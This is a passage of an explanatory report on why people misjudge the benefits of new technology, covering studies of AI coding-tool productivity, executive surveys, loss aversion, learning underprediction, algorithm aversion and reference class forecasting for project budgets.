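*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 studies of AI coding tools, likewise found more positive effects in people's perceptions than in objective measurements. It also notes that many questionnaires can't clearly record harm, because someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse. Another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), found that effects ranged over about 70 percentage points, with gains reported by users and sellers at the top and independently measured effects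 at the bottom.

These reviews do not measure how much people exaggerate, because the surveys and experiments usually involved different people, tasks and tools. METR notes that most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, while most of the experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier. Some of the gap could therefore reflect real improvement in the tools. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both beliefs and measurements from the same people on the same question.

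People who like a tool do not always say that it saves them a lot of time. In a survey of 2,898 engineers reported in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but about 60% said that it saved them less than an hour. If people based every judgement about a tool on how satisfied they were with it, these engineers should have reported larger savings.

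### Predicted and actual savings on simple tasks

Programming is skilled work, and the METR trial had few participants. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied much simpler tasks, with 2,691 participants in total. Half of the 24 tasks were easy and half were harder, but people could do even the harder ones in under five minutes without help. The easy ones included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and finding a spelling mistake in a sentence. The AI was a chatbot using GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

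In the first study, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it for 47% of tasks, although people in a separate sample had said they would use it for 33%. The difference was larger on easy tasks (38% against 20%). On each of five tasks, almost nobody expected to use AI, but between 21% and 54% of people did.

The second study compared predicted savings with actual ones. One sample of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, on a scale from 1 to 7. In another sample of 1,001, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or with AI, and timed them without showing them the clock. The researchers define the "speedup illusion" as

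predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI

and define an illusion about effort in the same way.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

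People misjudged time and effort in different ways. They knew roughly how long they would take alone but thought that AI would be twice as fast as it was. The error about AI's speed accounts for about 43 of the 48 seconds by which they overestimated the time saved. They were right about how much effort working with AI would take but expected working alone to be harder than it was. AI reduced effort by about two-thirds as much as people had predicted, but the time saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant.

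The error about time differs from the planning fallacy because these participants slightly overestimated how long they would take on their own. They also did not expect every kind of help to save the same amount of time, predicting a saving of only about 11 seconds when the helper was a highly intelligent fellow participant.

One likely cause is that people forgot about the work of using the chatbot. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted for the whole task. Reading and using the answer took another 37.6 seconds. On easy tasks, people with AI took ten seconds longer than people without it. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a closely related experiment in which AI saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and nothing on easy ones. The error could therefore shrink on longer tasks, where the time spent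 on the prompt matters less.

In Yu and colleagues' third study, of 592 people, some first did two tasks with AI, others did two tasks alone, and a control group only answered a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The difference came from using AI, since people who had started alone were no less likely to choose it than the control group. People who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone.

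Experience therefore made people's judgement of time slightly worse. But they never saw how long they had taken, so the result does not show that they would have ignored their actual times. Some may have kept using AI just because they had used it a moment earlier. The researchers did not follow anyone beyond that session, and people completing online tasks for pay may care less about speed than people with a deadline at work.

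### What executives expect

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 about what AI had done for their firms as a whole. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same about the number of jobs.

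The same executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. These figures are consistent, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people means about 1.5% more output per person. American executives were the most optimistic, forecasting a 2.25% rise in productivity.

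The contrast between past and future may not be wishful thinking. The average forecast of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percent a year, far below the gains that individual users report. The survey also did not record what executives had expected three years earlier, so their experience of "no effect" does not show that an earlier forecast failed.

Executives and workers disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Yotzov and colleagues asked American employees the same questions as executives, and the employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives may know about plans they have not announced, or the employees may know more about how little of their work the tools can do.

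Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs, who said on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because revenue takes time to catch up. The executives may also have overestimated the improvement, and the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

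These finance chiefs do not seem to be poor forecasters in general, since their forecasts of their own firms' sales for the coming year have closely matched the results. But they forecast sales every year and soon learn how accurate they were. They can't learn in the same way from forecasts of AI's effect, because no accounts show what sales would have been without AI.

Managers' enthusiasm also seems to be a poor guide to results. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), an article by the researcher Mark Ma, reports that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to their firms' productivity, while employees' feelings about AI had a strong one. Ma and colleagues analysed company accounts and millions of employees' reviews of their employers. Ma argues that layoffs in the name of AI make employees fear for their jobs, and that this lowers productivity.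 Productivity could also affect employees' feelings, because they may think better of AI at firms where it works well.

### Which findings test a forecast?

Only some of this evidence can show that a forecast was wrong, because much of it concerns beliefs about the past or forecasts whose outcome nobody knows yet.

| Evidence | What people predicted or reported | What researchers compared it with | Was a forecast tested against its own outcome? |
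|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Time with and without AI | Actual times for the same developers and set of tasks | Yes, on average across tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | Time and effort with and without AI | Results for a largely different group doing the same tasks | Partly, since the groups differed |
| METR's second trial | Time spent on each task | Times with and without AI | No |
| METR's survey | Past, present and future gains | Other answers by the same people | No |
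| METR's assessment of Anthropic | No forecast | The earlier pace of progress | No |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Productivity over the next three years | Nothing yet | Not until about the end of 2028 |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Productivity gains from AI | Revenue and job changes reported by the same executives | No, only for ordinary sales forecasts |

In the two studies that tested forecasts, people overestimated how much time the chatbots and coding assistants of 2024 and 2025 would save them. Yu and colleagues found this error in all four of their task categories, so one odd task cannot explain it. Both studies covered only AI, so they do not show whether people overestimate new tools in general.

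### When benefits arrive late

Firms often have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises above its starting point. While a firm trains staff and redesigns its work, its accounts show the cost but not the value of the new methods. Later, the extra sales appear in the accounts without the earlier investment that made them possible.

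Suppose a firm has 100 employees and annual sales of £10 million. In the first year after buying an AI system, ten employees spend all their time redesigning the firm's procedures, and sales drop to £9 million. Sales per employee have fallen by 10%, but the firm also has new procedures that may be worth £1 million. Sales return to £10 million in the second year and reach £11 million in the third. An executive surveyed after two years would truthfully report no gain, yet a forecast of a 10% gain by the third year would have been correct.

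Such delays have happened before. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, points out that electricity took decades to transform factories. Peck also quotes a workplace consultant who says that individuals report gains from AI while their companies see hardly any results, and that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with that code.

Both the individuals and the companies in that account could be right. If a new software feature takes 20 days from request to release, and five of those days are programming, a tool that halves the programming time saves 2.5 days, or 12.5% of the total, which the customer barely notices. The delay can even grow if programmers produce code faster than others can check it. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports an analysis of 28 million automated runs that build and test software. The number of runs completed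 had risen by 59%, but the median team was completing 7% less work on the main version of its code.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to represent such obstacles. They multiply the benefit that AI could bring by an organisational factor

*Ω* = *ω*₁ × *ω*₂

where *ω*₁ describes how well the firm's structure helps people use AI, and *ω*₂ how well its incentives do. Both range from 0 to 1. If each is 0.7, the firm gets only 49% of the possible benefit, so two moderate problems can halve the gain. Cho and colleagues did not estimate these numbers for any real firm. They do cite a field experiment in which AI raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15% on average, and by up to 36% for the least skilled, so measured gains can be substantial when the tool suits the work.

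The J-curve is a good reason not to treat the executives' reports of "no effect" as evidence of past over-optimism. It explains errors about single tasks much less well, because adding 27 and 56 with a chatbot doesn't require reorganising a firm. Later benefits also can't explain why developers believed that AI had already saved them time on tasks that it had slowed down. Learning to use a tool takes time too, but Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

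Managers can also use the J-curve as an excuse, because they can say of any disappointing system that the benefits are still to come. That forecast is testable only if it includes a date. The J-curve also implies that firms that redesign their work should gain more than similar firms that only buy licences. Researchers could check whether the firms whose finance chiefs reported the largest gains in 2025 have unusually high revenue growth in 2026 and 2027. If they do not, delay will look like a less likely explanation and exaggeration a more likely one.

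### When the tool improves

Today's tools are an imperfect standard for judging a forecast for 2028, which concerns tools that do not exist yet. In METR's survey, the median worker estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. People who overestimate the present gain may still be right about the future one if the tools improve enough.

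Something like this may have happened to the developers in METR's first trial. In early 2025, they believed that AI was saving them 20% of their time, but they were taking 19% longer with it. Those who returned for the second trial took 18% less time with AI, close to the saving they had wrongly believed in before. That result is too uncertain to show that AI had begun to save them that much time.

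People can therefore overrate what a tool does for them now and, like the forecasters of AI's test scores, underrate how quickly it will improve. A firm that relies on its staff's impressions may pay for a tool that saves no time. Careful testing can prevent that, but a firm that finds no benefit and never tests again may turn down a later version that works.

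## Why do people also turn down technology that would benefit them?

Researchers know less about mistaken refusals than about mistaken purchases, because a refusal leaves no overspent budget or missed deadline. The best-known explanation is that people care more about what a new technology takes away than about what it adds. They may also misjudge how fast they will learn to use the technology, or have sound reasons to refuse that enthusiasts overlook.

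### How losses can outweigh gains

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options, in 1979. In this theory, people do not judge an outcome by how well off it would leave them. They judge it as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is usually their present situation. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the value that people attach to an outcome *x* as

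*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 means each extra pound matters slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 measures loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

These numbers come from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. When a gamble offered an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger sum, the typical student wanted the win to be at least $202.

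Suppose a new scheduling system would give an office manager benefits worth £100 a month, such as faster bookings, but take away things worth £60 a month, such as a report the manager likes. The manager would be £40 better off. But the formula gives

100^0.88 − 2.25 × 60^0.88 = 57.5 − 82.6 = −25.1

so the manager refuses.

This result depends on the manager weighing the gain and the loss separately. A manager who first subtracted the loss from the gain would see a single gain of £40, which has a value of about 25.7, and would accept. The example also assumes that an estimate from gambles applies to a trade-off that involves no gambling.

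### Keeping what one has

Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer the current option more than its merits justify. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more highly because one owns it. In *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers*, Gourville (2006) describes the standard experiment on each and attributes both to loss aversion.

The economist Jack Knetsch offered one group of students a choice between a coffee mug and a large bar of Swiss chocolate, and 56% chose the mug. He gave a second group mugs and a third group chocolate, then let them swap. If owning something made no difference, about 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the chocolate owners should have swapped, but only 11% and 10% did.

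Richard Thaler and colleagues asked students who had just received a mug how much money they would take for it. They asked other students, without a mug, how much money they would find as attractive as a mug. The owners' answers averaged $7.12 and the other students' averaged $3.12. Neither group had to spend anything, so a dislike of spending can't explain the gap.

Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the setting. When Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) trained participants in the pricing procedure and kept their answers anonymous, the gap in mug prices disappeared. John List (2003) found that experienced traders of sports cards were much more willing to swap than inexperienced ones. Like the experienced traders, a purchasing officer who replaces equipment every year may be more willing to switch than a nurse who has used one records system for ten years.

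### Where the ninefold gap comes from

Gourville applies these findings to new products. Users take the product they already have as their reference point, so they see giving up whatever it does better as a loss. The new product's developers have worked with it for months or years, so it has become their reference point. They see being without its features as a loss and can hardly imagine anyone seeing it differently.

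Gourville says that users overvalue the benefits of what they have by a factor of three and that developers overvalue the benefits of their innovation by the same factor. If the new and old benefits are equally large, developers value the new ones three times as much as the old, while users value the old ones three times as much as the new. Gourville calls this ninefold difference the "9x effect".

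Only the users' factor in this calculation comes from measurements. In studies of goods such as mugs, lottery tickets, hunting licences and wine, owners wanted two to four times as much as other people would pay. Gourville assumes that the same factor applies to developers, but cites no measurement of how much they overvalue their products. Multiplying the two factors magnifies any error. If both were 2, the gap would be fourfold, and if both were 1.3, it would be less than twofold.

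The product failures that Gourville describes also have other possible explanations. Segway sold 6,000 of its electric scooters in 18 months, against forecasts of 50,000 to 100,000. Its makers were clearly too optimistic, but that doesn't show that the people who didn't buy a scooter would have benefited from one. By the end of 2005, Americans had bought more than 80 million DVD players but only 4 million TiVo video recorders. Gourville thinks that TiVo offered the larger improvement and sold less because it required people to change how they watched television. TiVo also charged a subscription, which would have put people off even without loss aversion.

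A review, *The Psychology of Intuitive Forecasts of New Product Utility*, leads to a nearly opposite prediction, that consumers will overvalue new technology and buy too much of it. Both predictions can hold for the same person at different times. For example, someone may buy a camera for its advanced features and then keep using the few buttons they already understand.

### How strong is loss aversion?

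The figure of 2.25 became a standard assumption in economics although it was based on 25 students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), reported a median of 1.69, with about 94% of the estimates above 1, the level at which losses and gains count equally.

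Narrower analyses have found weaker loss aversion. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the original data behind 19 estimates from gambling experiments and found an average loss aversion of 1.31. An analysis of 109 estimates from consumers' choices between brands found an average of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies. Of these analyses, the one of brand choices is closest to a decision about a product.

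Whether the office manager in the example refuses the new system depends on which of these figures is right.

| Loss aversion | Source of the figure | Value of the switch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | −25.1 | Refuse |
| 1.955 | Mean of 607 estimates | −14.2 | Refuse |
| 1.69 | Median of the same estimates | −4.5 | Refuse |
| 1.31 | Mean of 19 estimates from reanalysed data | +9.4 | Accept |
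| 1 | No loss aversion | +20.8 | Accept |

The manager refuses only if loss aversion exceeds (100 ÷ 60)^0.88, or about 1.57. The 0.88 exponent is also uncertain. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters, and the averages imply exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. Using 0.7 for both would lower the threshold to 1.43 without changing any decision in the table. But the estimates varied greatly between studies, partly depending on how researchers asked the questions, so no single set of numbers will predict how a particular manager decides.

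Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is general. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe an experiment in which people seemed loss averse when possible gains went up to $40 and possible losses only to $20, but not when both had the same range. A $15 loss is among the worst outcomes in the first case, while a $15 gain is only middling, so people may have been judging each amount against the other possible amounts. They also cite a review of 24 studies of gambles with equal possible gains and losses. Only four of those studies found loss aversion. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins quotes a review in which David Gal and Derek Rucker conclude that the evidence does not show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains.

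The average across many studies therefore supports loss aversion, but the effect may be weak or absent in a given setting. Brown and colleagues left out studies of the gap between buying and selling prices because most had not set out to measure loss aversion, so their average does not test the mug experiments on which Gourville relies.

### Cotton farmers in China

Few studies have measured people's loss aversion and compared it with when they adopted a real technology. Elaine Liu (2013) did so in *Time to Change What to Sow*, a study of Chinese farmers and Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to protect itself against bollworms. Liu asked the farmers when they had first planted it and measured their aversion to risk and losses by having them choose between lotteries for real money. Farmers who were more averse to risk or to losses had adopted Bt cotton later.

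Liu also found that farmers who gave too much weight to small probabilities had adopted earlier. Prospect theory includes this tendency as well. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman's formula for the weight of a probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 ÷ (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

so a 5% chance of a loss counts as if it were about 11%. A farmer who thinks this way will worry too much about a rare, devastating attack of bollworms and will pay more for a seed that prevents it. The same habit would put off a farmer who saw the new seed as the source of the rare disaster. Overweighting small risks can therefore speed up or slow down adoption, depending on whether people fear the new technology or the problem it solves.

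The study links lottery choices to a decision that affected people's incomes, which makes it better evidence than most laboratory work. But the farmers had decided about Bt cotton roughly ten years before Liu measured their preferences, and doing well after adopting early may have made some of them less worried about losses. Adopting late was not necessarily a mistake either, since a farmer who waited could see how the crop did in a neighbour's field.

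### Giving up too early

People who do try a new technology may drop it because they expect to stay bad at using it. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, asked 48 people to trace a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror. The participants predicted how many stars they would trace correctly in each of four five-minute rounds, practised for two minutes, and then predicted again.

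| | Stars in round 1 | Stars in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted before practising | 8.5 | 13.7 |
| Predicted after two minutes of practice | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Actual | 5.8 | 17.3 |

Before they practised, the participants were too optimistic about how well they would start. Two minutes later they were too pessimistic, and predicted they would end up less than half as good as they did. They earned more for accurate predictions, so they had a reason to take them seriously.

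Warnings hardly helped. In another experiment, Billeter and colleagues told 25 students that people expect too much before practising and too little afterwards. When they reminded the students of this after the practice, the average prediction for the first round rose only from 5.3 to 5.4 stars, but the students then traced an average of 8.3.

Billeter and colleagues think that beginners, who have to concentrate on every movement, fail to foresee how soon slow thinking will give way to fast, effortless thinking. The 47 participants in a later experiment expected the task to become more automatic, but by less than it did. Those who underestimated this change more also tended to underestimate their later performance more, with a correlation of about 0.4.

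This pessimism might lead people to reject useful products. Billeter and colleagues asked 33 students how much they would pay for a keyboard with the unfamiliar Dvorak layout, which its supporters say allows faster typing. The average fell from $8.30 before a trial to $6.58 after it. However, the lower price was not clearly a mistake, because some of the drop may have corrected initial optimism. In an earlier experiment with the same keyboard, students expected to type 32 words in their first round but managed only 17. They then underestimated their next result by only about two words. Researchers also dispute whether the Dvorak layout is faster.

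All of these experiments involved physical skills that people can improve within an hour. If the pattern also holds for software, an organisation that asks staff about a new system in its first week will be asking when they are most pessimistic. Billeter and colleagues cite research showing that buyers of new electronic devices tried for an average of only 20 minutes before giving up, and that half the products returned as defective worked perfectly.

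### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Forecasting software raises a special problem because even a very good forecast is often wrong. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how people react to such errors. In some of their experiments, participants used application details to predict how well business students would do, and a statistical model did the same. The participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own.

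Participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters. This held even for people who had seen the model beat the human. They had seen both make mistakes, but the model's mistakes reduced their trust more than the human's did. This may be partly because people hope a human will learn from errors and assume an algorithm will not.

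Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants estimated something, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in two ways. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and they were usually comparing it with other people rather than with themselves. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than other people did, which made their own forecasts less accurate.

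*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Xin Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies and found that whether people preferred AI or a human depended on the task. They favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and did not think the task needed personal treatment, as in detecting fraud. When either condition was missing, as in therapy or job interviews, they favoured a human. Some of these preferences are not errors, because a patient may reasonably want a therapist who knows what grief is like.

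Rejecting advice from a more accurate algorithm is a mistake if accuracy is all that matters. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reports meta-analytic evidence that people working with AI tend to do worse than AI alone on judgement tasks. When the AI gives a complete answer, someone who always accepted it would do as well as the AI. People who do worse must be overruling it in the wrong cases, whether from aversion to algorithms or overconfidence in their own judgement.

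### Good reasons to refuse or wait

Refusing a new technology can be sensible even when it looks like loss aversion. Buyers have good reason to wait if the technology is getting cheaper. For example, if a system costs £50,000 this year and £40,000 next year, and would save a firm £6,000 a year, the firm gains £4,000 by waiting a year. If the system would save £15,000 a year, the firm would lose £5,000 by waiting. The same reasoning applies to a technology that is getting better. The developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, so they would have lost no time on those tasks by waiting for later versions.

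Waiting also has value when a buyer is unsure and cannot undo the purchase. Suppose a clinic can buy a system for £100,000 that is equally likely to be worth £180,000 or £40,000. Buying now brings an average gain of £10,000. If the clinic waits a year, it can learn from other clinics which kind of system this is and buy only if it is good. Even if the delay costs £20,000 in missed benefits, the average gain is

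0.5 × (£180,000 − £100,000 − £20,000) = £30,000

Waiting is better, even though buying now would also be profitable on average. The calculation holds only if other clinics buy first, because nobody learns anything if they all wait.

Switching can also bring real losses, which Gourville divides into fees for changing supplier, time spent learning the new product, and things that work only with the old one, such as a collection of videotapes when people moved to DVDs. A buyer who counts these losses in full is not biased. In the example of the office manager, a supplier could easily see the £100 benefit, miss half of the £60 loss, and conclude that the manager is irrational.

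People who don't adopt a technology may also have less to gain from it than those who do. Tavneet Suri (2011) studied why many Kenyan farmers did not plant hybrid maize, although it greatly raised profits on average. She found that benefits and costs varied widely. The farmers who could have increased their yields the most often did not plant it because poor roads and distant suppliers made the seed expensive to obtain. Others planted it on and off because it made almost no difference to them. Suri concluded that the farmers' choices were largely rational. Someone who assumed every farmer would gain the average amount would have mistaken many sound decisions for reluctance.

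Other people never make a decision because they do not know that something better exists. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Great New Products Fail* points out that customers may misjudge the benefit of searching for a better product, especially in markets where little has changed recently. A firm that last compared payroll systems ten years ago, and found them all alike, may not know that better ones now exist, and a good argument for a new system cannot persuade the firm if it never hears it.

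Comparing newcomers with people who already have the old option can help separate status quo bias from differences in needs. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) found that new employees at Harvard University chose recently introduced health plans more often than long-standing employees did. The long-standing employees may have been biased towards their existing plan, but some may have stayed to keep a doctor they trusted. The comparison would be more convincing if switching were free and took no effort.

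### Optimistic planners and reluctant users

Planners can be too optimistic about a new system while its users are too reluctant, and loss aversion can contribute to both. Suppose a hospital's project team has spent two years preparing a new records system, while the nurses still use the old one. As in the scheduling example, the new system offers benefits worth 100 that the old one lacks, and the old one offers benefits worth 60 that the new one lacks.

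| Reference point | Change being judged | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (nurses) | Gain 100, lose 60 | 57.5 − 82.6 = −25.1 |
| New system (project team) | Lose 100, regain 60 | 36.7 − 129.5 = −92.8 |

The groups agree on every benefit and are equally loss averse, but each prefers the system it regards as normal. Team members who predict the nurses' behaviour by imagining what they themselves would do will expect nearly all the nurses to switch. This is the sound part of Gourville's argument, and it holds whether or not the gap is ninefold.

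The two errors combine in the benefit forecast. Suppose the team expects all 500 nurses to use the system and each to save two hours a week, for a total of 1,000 hours. If only half the nurses use it and each saves 1.2 hours, the total is 300 hours. Correcting only the time saved per nurse would lower the forecast to 600 hours, and correcting only the number of users would lower it to 500.

A budget overrun can also make people more reluctant. If the hospital cuts training to make up the money, more nurses will struggle alone through the first weeks, when people are most inclined to underestimate how fast they will learn. Those who go back to the old system reduce the savings that were supposed to pay for the new one.

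Planners and users can disagree in this way without either being biased. The hospital may gain from better records while the nurses do the extra typing. More training would help nurses who underestimate how quickly they will learn, but it would do much less for those who have correctly worked out that the system will lengthen their shifts.

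## What makes adoption forecasts more accurate?

Telling forecasters about a bias is the easiest remedy, but it rarely works by itself. In Buehler and colleagues' computer exercise, students who only recalled how late they had finished similar work still made optimistic predictions. Billeter and colleagues' warnings about learning barely changed anyone's forecast.

Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked 322 people across two studies how many days before or after their own predictions they usually finished projects. On average, they reported finishing slightly later than predicted, but knowing this did not make their predictions for a current project less optimistic.

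Asking people about relevant facts before they make a forecast can still help. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the other students in their subject. Researchers asked a second group about their own entrance scores and those of the other students before asking how well they expected to do. The second group's average rating was 20% lower, although both groups already knew the scores. The second group was still overconfident.

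### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting turns this kind of question into a procedure. Flyvbjerg gives three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar completed projects. It must be broad enough for useful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find out how far each project's result differed from its forecast, and put the differences in order.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution, and adjust its forecast to match.

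Suppose a hospital estimates that a records system will cost £10 million. It finds ten comparable projects, whose final costs differed from their estimates by −5, 0, 0, 5, 10, 20, 35, 60, 120 and 300%. The hospital has no reason to think it will do better or worse than the others, so it can base its budget on those differences.

| Basis for the budget | Addition | Budget | Past projects it would have covered |
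|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own estimate | 0% | £10 million | 3 of 10 |
| Median overrun | 15% | £11.5 million | 5 of 10 |
| Mean overrun | 54.5% | £15.45 million | 7 of 10 |
| Enough for eight cases in ten | 60% | £16 million | 8 of 10 |

The right budget depends on who bears the risk. A hospital with no reserves might want the £16 million. Flyvbjerg suggests the median for an investor with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others, but this works only if the savings are about as large as the overruns. A health ministry that budgeted the median of £11.5 million for each of 100 of these systems would set aside £1.15 billion but could expect to pay about £1.545 billion, so it should budget for the mean.

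The chance of exceeding the £16 million budget is also higher than 20%. If the new project is no different from the other ten, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. Three of those places are above the 60% overrun, so the chance of exceeding the budget is 3 in 11, or 27%.

Friesdorf tested the method on personal projects in four further studies with 1,425 participants. Participants recalled when they had finished relevant past projects before predicting when they would finish a current one. This made the predictions less optimistically biased in three of the four studies.

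### From transport to government policy

The British government was the first to require the method for large transport projects. The Treasury told departments in 2003 to correct their forecasts for optimism, and in 2004 the Department for Transport published percentages, known as uplifts, to add to cost estimates. Flyvbjerg had calculated these from completed projects.

| Type of project | Projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
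|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

For IT systems, Flyvbjerg could give only a range of 10–200% to add to the estimated cost, taken from an earlier report and without probabilities. A system estimated at £10 million would then have a budget of between £11 million and £30 million.

Planners first used the uplifts in October 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The company promoting the line had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Engineers reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the rail uplifts instead. They calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. Nobody can check these figures directly, because the city later built parts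 of two planned lines as a single shorter route.

Other countries have followed. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark also made the method compulsory, and that governments from Australia to Switzerland have used it on individual projects. Ireland's roads agency has published *RCF Guidelines for National Road Projects*. In Britain, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's guide to judging spending proposals, requires officials to raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefits. Officials should base the size of each adjustment on their organisation's own past errors if it has recorded them.

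The instruction about benefits matters because errors in cost and benefit compound. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005), 12 urban rail projects cost 40.3% more than forecast on average and carried 47.8% fewer passengers. If benefits are proportional to passengers, a line forecast to deliver £2 of benefit for each £1 spent would deliver about £0.74 (2 × 0.522 ÷ 1.403). Yet the Department for Transport had applied reference class forecasting only to costs (Park, 2021, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*).

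### Did the budgets become more accurate?

Park compared 39 large British transport projects approved after the rule took effect with 50 earlier British projects from a Treasury study, and with 68 American transport projects whose planners had used a different method. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and American planners aimed for 70%.

| Projects | Average overrun | Target share within budget | Actual share within budget |
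|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, before the rule | 38% | None | Not reported |
| Britain, after the rule | 5% | 50% | 62% |
| United States | 8% | 70% | 53% |

Part of the British improvement comes from planners raising their estimates. A railway that costs £140 million is 40% over an estimate of £100 million, but exactly on budget if planners had already added 40% to that estimate. The result therefore shows that budgets became more realistic, but it doesn't show that projects became cheaper.

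The forecasts for individual projects also remained poor. After the rule took effect, costs ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Similarly, Buehler and colleagues found that when students connected their past delays to a new exercise, the bias disappeared but the typical error was as large as before.

The comparison with earlier projects is weak because the Treasury study covered many kinds of public project, not just transport. Comparison with the American projects helps rule out a general improvement in forecasting as the explanation, although the two countries differ in other ways. Park's data also leave out cancelled projects and cost increases before approval.

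Other evidence is mixed. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found that the method generally did well, with several exceptions. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but other statistical methods were better once a detailed design existed. In Iceland, a study of 110 transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, because the existing forecasts were fairly accurate.

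The accuracy of reference class forecasting, which bases predictions on past projects, seems to depend heavily on how similar those projects are to the new one. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that the method forecast cost and time more accurately than two standard techniques, one that simulates many possible outcomes and one that projects forward from the work done so far. But Cantarelli and colleagues note that it was more accurate only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

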